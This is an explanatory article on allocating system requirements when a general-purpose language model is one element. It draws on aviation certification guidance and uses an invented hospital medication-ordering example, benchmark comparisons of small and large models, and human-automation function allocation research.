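# Allocating requirements in a system that contains a general-purpose AI model

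## How requirements are assigned to parts of a system, and what a general-purpose model changes

Requirements allocation is the part of systems engineering in which engineers decide what each part of a system must do. They start from what people need, turn those needs into statements that can be tested, and assign each statement to a part of the system, such as a pump, a program or a trained operator. The practice developed for parts that are designed for a particular purpose. A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single purpose. The same model can summarise a medical record, write a database query and translate a letter, so engineers who build one into a larger system must work out how much of the practice still applies.

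An *element* is any part of a system that engineers can assign requirements to, whether hardware, software, a model or a person. A *function* is something the system must do, stated without saying which element does it. *Allocation* means assigning a function or requirement to the element that must fulfil it. *Traceability* means recording links from each requirement to its source, to the design that meets it and to the tests that check it.

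### From a need to a test

Two international standards describe the general process. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 (2023) covers the whole life of a system, from stakeholders' needs through system requirements, architecture and design to building, integration and testing. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 (2018) covers the requirements themselves, each of which should be necessary, unambiguous and verifiable, and should state only one thing. Civil aviation has its own guideline for aircraft and their systems, ARP4754B, which the standards body SAE International published in 2023. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the guideline as ED-79B. A companion document, SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), adds explanations for putting the guideline into practice, which are recommendations rather than regulatory requirements.

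Aircraft braking illustrates the steps (the figures are invented). An airline wants to serve airports with short runways. Engineers turn that need into a system requirement that the aircraft shall stop within 1,500 metres of touchdown at maximum landing weight on a wet runway. They then list functions, such as slowing the aircraft and keeping its wheels from locking, and allocate them to parts of the system. Wheel brakes, wing spoilers and reverse thrust share the job of slowing the aircraft, while a brake controller made up of speed sensors, a valve and software keeps the wheels from locking. The engineers give the software its own requirement, that it shall command the valve to release pressure within 20 milliseconds of detecting that a wheel is about to lock.

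Testing then goes through the same levels in reverse, from the software up to the aircraft. Engineers feed recorded wheel speeds to the software, run the whole controller on a rig, and finally land the aircraft on a wet runway. They record which requirement each test addresses. Certification also covers abnormal conditions, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, so the engineers also test invalid inputs, degraded sensor data and equipment failures.

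Some requirements result from a design decision and do not trace directly to a higher requirement. ARP4754B calls these *derived requirements*. (Elsewhere in systems engineering, the phrase often covers any requirement that engineers deduce from a higher one.) For example, if the team chooses an electrically driven valve, somebody must specify what the valve does while the aircraft switches between power sources, even though the airline never asked for that. Since nobody examined the derived requirement at the level above, the team passes it to the safety analysts, who check whether it introduces a new hazard.

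*Verification* shows that an element or system meets its requirements, while *validation* concerns whether those were the right requirements. In ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, validation means confirming that the system serves its intended use. ARP4754B uses the word for an earlier check that the requirements are correct and complete. A controller that releases pressure in 18 milliseconds passes verification, but if wet runways turn out to require release within 10, the requirement was wrong and validation should have caught it. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" to refer to the data they hold back to tune a model during training, so mixed teams need to use the word carefully.

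The amount of evidence needed depends on what happens when the function fails. Under ARP4754B, analysts classify each failure by its worst effect, and the class sets an *assurance level*, the rigour that engineers must apply in development. Catastrophic failures call for level A, hazardous ones for B, major for C, minor for D, and failures with no safety effect for E. The level governs the development process because engineers can't measure a failure rate for a design mistake in advance, as they can for a worn seal. They may give an element a lower level than its function where independent elements can compensate for one another's failures.

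### Three assumptions that a general-purpose model breaks

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour is determined by billions of numerical weights rather than written rules. Its supplier trains it by adjusting the weights until it predicts the next fragment of text well, then trains it further to follow instructions. In use, the model extends the text it receives, called the *prompt*, one fragment at a time. The prompt usually combines standing instructions with a user's question and any relevant documents. The model only produces text, but that text can include a *tool call*, which is a request in an agreed format, such as to look up a blood test. Ordinary software around the model recognises the request, runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt.

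Such a model is a *general-purpose model*: its supplier trains it without one intended application. Two organisations therefore matter. The *model supplier* trains and provides the model, and the *system builder* puts it into a system with a purpose. Take an invented hospital ward whose builder uses one model in four *roles*, each role being a function, or a small set of functions, that the model performs under a fixed configuration. It summarises patients' records, extracts medication orders from doctors' notes, checks orders against the record, and answers patients' questions. The process that served for the brake controller now runs into trouble, because it rests on three assumptions:

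1. Designers know an element's functions when they design it.
2. Every part of the implementation answers to a requirement.
3. Engineers can verify an element against its own specification before they integrate it.

A supplier builds a brake controller because somebody needs its function. The supplier of the ward's model finished training it before the ward system existed, and the builder then looked for uses for it. The builder can add a fifth role next month by writing another prompt, without changing the model. Engineers have long bought general-purpose parts such as computer processors, which run any program loaded onto them. But a processor's maker publishes what each instruction does and tests the chip against that document, so a builder can write software for it and trace the software to requirements. Prompts have no such reference manual, so a builder finds out what an instruction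 in a prompt does largely by trying it.

Avionics strictly applies the assumption that every part traces to a requirement, and treats code that no requirement explains as a defect to resolve. Neural networks of any size fit this assumption poorly. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by their joint committee on AI in aviation for an August 2025 meeting with the US regulator, contrasts conventional engineering with machine learning. In conventional engineering, people design for other people to read, and source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the training process develops the detailed design, which neither traces directly to functional needs nor makes direct sense to a human reader. When engineers train a small network to estimate a landing distance, the network as a whole still traces to a requirement, even though no single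 weight does. A general-purpose model also has *unallocated capabilities*, which are whole skills that no requirement calls for. The ward's model, for example, can write verse and computer code, which the ward does not require.

Verifying a part before integration is harder for two reasons. The first applies to all neural networks. Software testers measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, and a gap in coverage points to untested code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that this measure is of little use for neural networks, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can reach 100% coverage. The second reason is specific to general-purpose models. The behavior of the ward's order checker depends on its prompt, its tools and the records that software gives it,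 all of which the builder supplies. The supplier can test the bare model on benchmarks it chooses, but it has no specification for an order checker to test against, and the order checker doesn't exist until the builder configures the model.

### What aviation's guidance gives up, and what it keeps

Aviation has had to decide which of these assumptions it can relax for machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also start from the observation that existing aviation standards are written for systems whose behaviour people specify explicitly, trace and verify by deterministic testing. EASA (2026), the European regulator, takes a similar view in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, conceding that "flow-down of requirements" may not fully describe learned behaviour. Yet it suggests that authorities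 begin by asking an applicant what high-level task the system is intended to support. Another question in the same group is what the system should not be used for.

The guidance defines its main unit of analysis around that known task. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, 2024) places an "AI/ML constituent" between the system and its individual hardware and software items. This is a bounded collection of items, at least one containing a trained model, that engineers group "to support one AI-based subsystem function". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the equivalent in the draft industry standard, the machine learning constituent, as models plus their data processing "that perform a specific function". The committee's own slides define it as one or more models and their data processing "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes", without specifying how many functions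 it serves. All these definitions allow several models to serve one function, but none describes one model serving several functions, as in the ward's case.

Inside this unit, the guidance relaxes the other two assumptions. EASA replaces the tracing of each line of code with *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the constituent meets its requirements, and that it can handle new data. The draft standard also drops some verification of isolated parts. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers cannot establish item by item whether the implemented model still matches the trained one, so they must assess this in the integrated system or software.

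These concessions are tolerable because the function is known. Engineers derive from it an *operational domain*, the stated range of inputs and conditions in which the function must work. EASA distinguishes this domain, defined for the whole system, from a more detailed "operational design domain" for the constituent, and treats a correct and complete definition of the latter as a precondition for good training data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly counts a model's output as intended behaviour when the input lies inside the domain and as unintended when it lies outside, and expects data to cover the domain's valid inputs. Without a known function, there is nothing to judge the data against. On the ward, the builder can still write a domain for each role and collect test cases from it, but the supplier chose the training data with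 no ward in mind. The builder can therefore recover the testing half of the argument much more readily than the training half.

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function shows how easily a narrow model fits existing processes. The function suggests efficient altitudes to a pilot, who makes the decision. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at level D. The company gave the FAA the network's design and operational domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results against the function's requirements. The two then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved "issue paper", a document it uses to settle novel certification questions case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, take the project as proof that existing processes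 can accommodate learned software. The project is good evidence for a model with one modest function, which Collins knew before training began, but it gives little guidance on using a model that has already been trained without a specific function in mind.

### How far the guidance reaches in 2026

EASA accepts only a limited range of machine learning, even for narrow models. Issue 02 of its concept paper covers only offline learning, in which training ends before approval and the model stays frozen afterwards. For supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, EASA will initially accept nothing at levels A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the policy as confined to supervised learning, but the concept paper also allows unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, at level D. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which rewards steer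 the training. Suppliers commonly use reinforcement learning to train language models, so many of these models would fall outside Issue 02 for that reason alone.

The industry standard that should give applicants a detailed route, called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE, has not yet been published. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover models that learn offline under supervision and do not adapt in service, up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement on guidance for levels A or B, so applicants cannot use the standard if the failure analysis calls for either level.

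| Worst effect of failure | Assurance level | Learning methods EASA initially accepts (Issue 02) | Learning methods in draft ED-324/ARP6983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | None | None |
| Hazardous | B | None | None |
| Major | C | Supervised | Supervised |
| Minor | D | Supervised, unsupervised | Supervised |

The draft standard and EASA's document stop at the same level for aircraft but differ slightly for air traffic management, which uses separate scales on which 1 is the strictest level. There, the draft standard reaches software assurance level 2 and assurance level 3, both of which EASA excludes for now. EASA also doesn't allow the level to be reduced for items inside a constituent, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the Collins network also received no relief for being only a component.

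Formal European rules for AI in aviation are still at the proposal stage. EASA published its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in November 2025 and describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA has left generative AI, which includes language models, for a later extension. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

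EASA has moved faster on the concept paper. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), open for comment until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning, rule- and knowledge-based AI, and systems that act with a remote human or no human. According to an unsigned blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft brings large language models into scope and cautiously opens the way to off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical the application may be and careful evaluation of performance. The draft reportedly still covers only systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. If the summary is accurate, an applicant could bring EASA a general-purpose model but would first have to specify the job it is for.

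## Listing the functions and choosing what kind of element performs each

Engineers first list what the system must do, before anyone decides that a language model will do any of it. Each entry should make sense whether a nurse, a program or a model performs the function, as in "warn the doctor when an order conflicts with a recorded allergy". "The assistant" is not a suitable entry because it names an element, and probably one that performs several functions with very different consequences. An assessor would have to separate those functions before judging how bad a failure would be. A builder could also add a function to "the assistant" by writing another prompt, and would have no reason to update the list.

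For each function, engineers record the inputs, the outputs, the worst credible failure and how often the system calls it. The worst credible failure is the most harmful outcome that could realistically follow from an error, and it later determines the assurance level. Engineers use the call frequency to convert an error rate into the expected time between failures. A function that fails once in 10,000 calls will fail on average every ten days if called 1,000 times a day, but only once in 27 years if called daily.

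### The ward's functions

The invented hospital ward serves as the example from here on. Its doctors write 1,000 medication orders a day as free text, such as "amoxicillin 500 mg tds 7/7", which means three times a day for seven days. Conventional software holds the dose limits for each drug. The hospital's target is that at most 1 wrong order in 100,000 reaches a patient, or about one every 100 days. The builder's list has five entries:

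| Function | Inputs | Outputs | Worst credible failure | Uses per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a patient's record | Notes, test results, past medication | One-page summary for the doctor | Summary omits a severe allergy and the doctor prescribes the drug | 200 |
| Turn a doctor's note into a structured order | Free-text note | Drug, dose, route, frequency, duration | Order gives a fatal dose or the wrong drug | 1,000 |
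| Check an order against the record | Structured order, patient's record | Pass, or a warning with a reason | A dangerous order passes | 1,000 |
| Enforce dose limits | Structured order, age, weight, table of limits | Accept or reject | An overdose passes | 1,000 |
| Answer patients' questions | Question, relevant parts of the record | Reply in plain language | Patient stops taking a vital medicine | 300 |

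The target applies to the whole system, and every function except answering patients affects it. If the summary omits an allergy, the doctor may write a harmful order, which the extraction step then copies correctly. If extraction turns 10 mg into 100 mg, the dose limit will probably stop the order. But a change from 10 mg to 15 mg may well stay within the limit, where only the check against the record can catch it. Extraction and checking therefore need separate entries, even though one model could do both in a single call.

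### Code, a specialised model or a shared one

Some functions should stay with people. For the rest, the builder chooses among conventional code, a *specialised model* trained for one function, and a role for a general-purpose model that also serves other functions.

The choice depends first on how easily engineers can specify the function. If they can write rules that give the correct output for every input, they should use code, which they can trace and test in the ordinary way. Enforcing a dose limit, for example, takes a lookup and a comparison, and a model would only add errors. Nobody can write rules for every abbreviation that doctors use, but the hospital can collect thousands of notes and pair each with the correct order. Those pairs specify the function by example, which suits a specialised model. Answering patients' questions is harder to specify with rules or examples, so a general-purpose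 model is probably the only practical candidate.

Unusual inputs complicate this, because a specialised model's training examples may not include them. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that improves small models by *fine-tuning*, or training them further on examples of a task. More training did not help where the small model lacked the necessary knowledge, or where inputs broke the assumptions of the task, for example by stating a false premise. The system identified 17 of 100 examples in a set of school mathematics problems as inputs of this kind and left them out of the training data. On the ward, such an input might be a note that reads "continue as discussed", which contains no order to extract.

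Sharing a model between functions also creates a risk that is independent of the model's average quality. If the same model extracts an order and checks it, it can misread an abbreviation the same way both times and approve its own error. Using a separate model for one of the two functions reduces that risk, provided that the two models make different mistakes.

### The evidence on small specialised models

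Belcak and colleagues make the best-known case for specialised models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They write about *agents*, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. They define a small model as one that runs on a consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly fewer than 10 billion weights. They mainly argue that an agent's prompts already confine a large model to a narrow part of its abilities, so a small model fine-tuned for those prompts would be enough. The small model would also be easier to train to produce the one output format that the surrounding code requires. They say that serving a model with 7 billion weights costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

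Belcak and colleagues answer the objection that larger models understand language better, even on narrow tasks, by arguing that studies of scale leave out fine-tuning and that agents break their work into steps too simple to need broad understanding. They are less sure about a second objection, that a shared large model keeps its hardware busier and spares each builder the cost of running a separate model, and they accept that the economics vary from case to case. They estimate that small models could take over 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, all open-source agents. These figures are the researchers' judgements about what each agent uses its model for, and they did not test any replacement.

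To convert an existing agent, they recommend logging its calls, removing sensitive data, grouping the calls into recurring tasks, and fine-tuning a small model for each task, with 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb. A builder with a function list already knows most of the tasks, and the ward would generate that many orders in 10 to 100 days. Correct answers are harder to get, because the logs include the large model's mistakes. Unless somebody corrects the examples, a small model trained on them will learn some of those mistakes.

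In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Wactorz, a working home-automation system that calls a language model for five functions. They ran nine models on 280 cases drawn from a real household and a real office. The table compares the best all-round local model they tested, which ran on a single desktop machine, with the strongest model they rented from a supplier.

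| Function (number of cases) | Gemma4 26B, local | Claude Sonnet 5, rented |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the user's request (36) | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| Classify the home-automation action (28) | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| Choose which devices to operate (116) | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Plan an automation (50) | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Write the automation's code (50) | 80.0% | 100.0% |

Only the difference in writing code was statistically significant. Kasnesis and colleagues suspect that they had too few cases to show a difference in operating devices, because Sonnet 5 did better on all five cases where the models differed. They then ran the live system with the rented model doing only the planning and coding. It succeeded in 39 of 43 cases, the same as when the rented model did everything, at 28% of the cost. These figures exclude three cases that hit faults outside the models. With those included, it succeeded in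 39 of 46, compared with 40 when the rented model did everything. This supports choosing a model separately for each function, but an error rate of several per cent is thousands of times higher than the ward's target.

For the ward, the failures matter more than the averages. The researchers asked for devices that existed only at the other site, where the right response was to do nothing. One small model, Gemma4 E2B, operated something anyway in 87.2% of these cases. Another, Qwen3.5 0.8B, returned an empty list for every request, so it scored perfectly on the impossible ones but never turned anything on. Restricting the output to devices in the building would not have solved the problem, because 53 of the 70 commands issued for impossible requests already named a real but wrong device there. An order extractor could fail the same way by replacing a drug that the hospital doesn't stock with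 a similarly named one that it does. Larger models also made mistakes. Asked to turn on the living-room lights when the door opened, in a house with no door sensor, the fully rented configuration switched on every light in the house.

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a similar pattern for 16 openly available models of up to 32 billion weights. On 30 artificial tasks of increasing difficulty, the best of them passed 60.0% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 59.6%. The two were equivalent on tasks that needed a single tool call. On long plans with several constraints, GPT-5 passed 10% of runs and the smaller model passed none. The smaller model cost about a fifteenth as much per passed task when run on the researchers' own computer, and about a third as much when run on rented hardware. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the gap on long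 plans may now be wider.

Cost is a weak reason to prefer a small model on the ward. Across the home-automation tests, Sonnet 5 cost about 4 cents a call, so 1,000 order checks a day would cost about $43. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also favours small models by default but keeps large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgements that need nuanced understanding. Checking an order against a long and untidy record is plausibly one of those cases.

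Some systems choose a model at run time. In *Delegent* (2026), a small model takes over a large model's easy subtasks, which cut spending on the large model to a third on a coding benchmark with no loss in tasks solved. This design complicates allocation because the model that performs a given step can vary between requests, so engineers would have to show that either model can meet the step's requirement. Wactorz avoids this problem because its software can identify each function before calling it, and the model assigned to that function is a fixed setting that an assessor can read.

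### A cruise altitude and a route on Mars

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, the pilot's altitude adviser described earlier, is about the easiest case for a specialised model. It has one advisory output at level D, and it replaced a conventional algorithm, so people already knew how to define a right answer. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford of Collins Aerospace says the company judges a feature by what it does and how it affects safety, whether it is a neural network or ordinary software. That approach is practical when engineers can specify the required behaviour as fully as they could here.

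In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude, the much less tightly specified function of planning two drives for the Perseverance rover. Human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, the fixed points where the rover starts following new instructions. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

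Before sending the commands to the rover, the engineers checked the model's work by running them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verifying more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Anthropic, which supplied the model, adds in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. JPL describes the route as planned without input from human route planners, whereas Anthropic reports that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that the model had not received showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers; an earlier one, Spirit, got permanently stuck in it in 2009.

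The engineers estimate that using the model this way would halve planning time. Two drives are too few to show how often the model proposes a bad route, but the simulation and the review make the allocation less dependent on that rate. The model also performs only one of several functions. Perseverance's own AutoNav software steers around obstacles between waypoints. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the rover now makes almost all its journeys without direct human intervention, and that NASA is still testing the AI tool for preparing routes. Purpose-built software called the On Board Planner handles scheduling, and *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) credits it with reducing wasted time and energy. A single entry for "the rover's AI" would have merged three functions that NASA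 assigns to three different elements.

### The ward builder's choice

On the ward, code should enforce the dose limits. It could also do part of the checking, since comparing an order with a coded list of allergies is also a lookup. The general-purpose model is suited to writing summaries and answering patients' questions. Extraction is the best candidate for a specialised model, because the hospital can collect examples of it and a separate extractor might not misread the same things as the checker.

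The builder in the example nevertheless gives all four language functions to one general-purpose model and leaves only the dose limits to code. Kasnesis and colleagues describe using a single model as the usual practice. It saves the builder a second contract and the work of correcting thousands of training examples, but it leaves the ward with weaker protection than JPL had. A simulator can show that a route would tip the rover over, whereas the dose-limit software can only reject an extreme dose and can't determine whether the doctor meant 10 mg or 15 mg.

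## Dividing functions between people and the model

The ward builder has given four language functions to one model and the dose limits to code, and must also decide what the doctors, nurses and pharmacists do. Human-factors researchers use *function allocation* in a narrower sense, to mean dividing work between people and machines. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a literature review from Idaho National Laboratory, starts with the questions of whether full automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, somebody has to divide the work, and on the ward both answers are no.

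Researchers have argued since 1951 about how to divide functions between people and machines. Their debate is a useful precedent because a person, like a general-purpose model, was not designed for one function. A nurse can take a patient's blood pressure, calm a relative and notice a mislabelled drip, and no specification lists everything a nurse can do.

### Comparing abilities

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council that included a list of 11 abilities. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints and defends the list. People appeared to surpass the machines of the day at six of the abilities: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning from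 examples to a general rule, and exercising judgement. Machines appeared better at the other five: responding quickly and with precise force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

Engineers who follow the list literally work out which abilities a function needs, then assign it to a person or a machine, whichever is better at them. They would have a machine enforce a dose limit, which takes calculation and repetition, and a person interpret a doctor's scribbled note, which takes pattern recognition and judgement.

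A language model fits neither column of Fitts's list well. Jordan's 1963 critique summarized the list as the idea that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. The ward's model can often interpret an abbreviation that no programmer anticipated, which Fitts would have counted as a human strength. But it may copy 10 mg as 100 mg once in a few thousand orders, and an engineer who thinks of it as a machine in Fitts's sense will not expect that error.

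### What the comparison leaves out

Jordan accepted the facts on the list but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that if engineers can describe a person's work in the terms they use for a machine, they can build a machine to do it, so the comparison always leads them to replace the person. He saw people and machines as complementary. De Winter and Dodou reply that Fitts and his co-authors credited people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as judgement. That reply has weakened as machines have improved, and de Winter and Dodou acknowledged in 2011 that machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning.

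*MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) objects to the question of who does what. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) It argues that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, rather than simply taking over a piece of their work. Designers, it concludes, should therefore ask how people and machines can get along together. On the ward, a doctor who receives a summary has less to read but must judge it without having seen what the model left out. Doctors who rarely read a full record may also become slower at finding what matters in one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them.

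De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory rather than a design method. They say it captures the main regularity in the history of automation, which is that people hand over a function once machines do it better. They also point out that Fitts and his co-authors foresaw much of the later criticism. The 1951 report warned that pilots who relied on an autopilot might lose their manual skill, and urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. Theories of complementarity, by contrast, provide no explicit way to decide whether to automate a particular function.

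That last point is fair, since the builder needs an answer for every row of the function list. But a theory that predicts what people will automate is not a basis for deciding what a hospital should automate. Fitts later called his list "trivial and somewhat misleading". For the ward, comparing abilities is most useful for ruling out elements that cannot perform a function. The builder then has to ask, as Dekker and Woods would, how each remaining option affects the people around it.

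### Degrees of automation

A person and a machine can share a function. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four types of function that engineers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Engineers can automate each type to a different level, and the scale for decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

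The difference between neighbouring levels can matter more than the choice of model. At level 5, the ward's software would send an extracted order to the pharmacy only after the doctor approved it. At level 6, it would send the order after one minute unless the doctor objected. If an emergency called the doctor away, the patient would wait for the medicine at level 5, while at level 6 the software would send an order that nobody had read.

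Levels of automation are less useful for predicting how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human–automation interaction, describe a frustrating gap between what models based on these levels predict and what happens in real life. They also recall a 1985 complaint that allocation methods assumed the existence of the human performance data engineers would need to compare people with machines. The builder can use the scale to describe the choices but will have to measure how well the doctors perform.

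### Five requirements, applied to the ward

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, do not try to find the best allocation. They set out five requirements that any allocation should meet, using "agent" for a person or an automated element:

1. Each agent can perform each function it receives.
2. Each agent can perform all its functions together.
3. The agents can coordinate with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
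4. The allocation supports the way the work unfolds over time.
5. The allocation results from deliberate design decisions.

If the builder tests whether the model extracts orders well enough, the result is weak evidence of how well it checks them. A model's abilities are uneven in ways that would be surprising in a person. In the home-automation tests described earlier, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 was better at writing an automation's code than at planning it. The builder therefore has to test each function separately, on the ward's own notes and records.

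The results are also valid only until the supplier replaces the model. Fitts and his co-authors similarly limited their comparison to "present-day machines" and admitted that they couldn't foresee what later machines would do. The next version of a language model might write better summaries but misread more abbreviations, so the builder should record the model version, prompt and test cases for each comparison, and repeat it before switching.

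Improving the model can undermine an allocation that relies on people to catch its errors. If 25 doctors share the ward's 1,000 daily orders and the model gets 1 in 200 wrong, each doctor sees an error about every 5 days. With a better model that gets 1 in 5,000 wrong, each doctor sees one about every 125 days, and may have stopped looking by then. Feigh and Pritchett cite consistent findings that people monitor automation poorly, and note that the 1951 report suggested having machines monitor people instead. The ward's dose-limit software does this by checking doctors' orders for excessive doses.

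Designers often automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Feigh and Pritchett call this leftover allocation, and warn that it can produce an incoherent job with sudden peaks in workload. On the ward, a pharmacist could end up with the orders the model flags, the notes it can't extract information from and the patients' questions it declines to answer. Each task may be manageable alone, but all three are likely to grow on the same day. The work is more coherent if the pharmacist handles only problems with orders, because reading a patient's record once then informs several decisions.

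The model does not get tired, but the builder has to test all its roles under a realistic load. If replies slow down when hundreds of requests arrive at once, a doctor may prescribe before the model's summary appears.

Dividing work between people and the model creates the further work of coordinating them. Once the model extracts orders, somebody has to confirm them, deal with notes it cannot interpret, and tell the pharmacist when a doctor changes an order after the check. Feigh and Pritchett call these *teamwork functions*, as opposed to the *taskwork* of treating patients. The function list should include them, each with its worst credible failure. Timing also matters, because a warning about one patient may cause a second mistake if it appears while the doctor is writing an order for another.

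Coordination also requires somebody to answer for the result. A person can delegate both a task and the responsibility for it to a colleague, but automation has no sense of responsibility and cannot take it on. In its roadmap for AI safety, the FAA similarly warns against treating AI as a person and insists that accountability rest with the designers and developers, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

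**Supporting the flow of work.** A thousand orders a day is about 42 an hour on average, but doctors write many of them after the morning round. If 300 arrive between nine and ten and the model flags 5% of them, the pharmacist has 15 to resolve. At three minutes each, they take 45 minutes of that hour, leaving little time for a telephone call. The builder also needs a plan for when the supplier's service goes down. Doctors could type structured orders by hand if they have kept in practice. Feigh and Pritchett note that many such problems show up only in a detailed simulation or in operation, so the builder should rehearse a busy morning and an outage before launch.

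**Deciding deliberately.** Feigh and Pritchett want engineers to allocate functions before they build the technology and its screens. Once redesign becomes expensive, organisations tend to compensate for a bad allocation with procedures and training. Builders can easily skip deliberate allocation when adding a role takes only another prompt. The builder should record why each function went to the model, to code or to a person, and what finding would justify reversing that choice. A companion paper, *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, proposes measures that could supply such findings, including measures of workload, interruptions and mismatches between responsibility and authority.

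### Review is a function too

People often deal with an unreliable model by having someone review its output. Reviewing is a new function, so it needs its own entry on the list and evidence that somebody can perform it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) lists training, design and automation as Fitts's main remedies for human error. Training alone cannot help a reviewer who lacks the necessary information or time.

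A doctor who sees only "amoxicillin, 500 mg, three times a day, seven days" can tell whether the order is plausible, but not whether it matches the note, so the screen has to show the note next to the order. EASA asks for something similar in its guidance under the name *operational explainability*, which Bezzecchi and colleagues define as giving users understandable, reliable and relevant information at the right time and level of detail.

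Summaries are harder to review. Nothing in a summary shows that an allergy was omitted, so the doctor can find the omission only by reading the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. The builder should not rely on the doctor to catch omissions. Code can print every coded allergy above the summary, whatever the model writes.

How much the hospital can rely on a review depends on the reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of errors they notice. Suppose again that the model extracts 1 order in 200 wrongly, or five a day. To meet the hospital's target of 1 wrong order in 100,000, the steps after extraction can together miss at most 1 in 500 of those errors. If doctors catch 95%, the check against the record and the dose limits must together catch 96% of the rest. The remaining errors will tend to be the difficult ones, since they have already looked right to a doctor.

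The builder can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in a trial. If the doctors catch all 59 planted errors, the builder can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of errors like those. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, such as confusing two drugs with similar names, and should be about as rare, because people look harder when they expect mistakes. At one error per 200 orders, planting 59 takes 11,800 orders, or about 12 days' work on the ward. If the trial uses live orders, software must stop any planted error that a doctor approves. The builder can't assume the same catch rate if the doctors, the screen or the time per order changes.

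### Recording who has authority

In aviation, EASA uses *AI levels* to record how a system divides authority between its user and the AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues list three groups: assistance to people (levels 1A and 1B), human–AI teaming (2A and 2B) and advanced automation (3A and 3B). An AI level is separate from an assurance level. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper describes the division in terms close to the four types of function that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish:

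| AI level | What the system does | Authority of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the user's decision | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions as the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the user stepping in when alerted | Limited |
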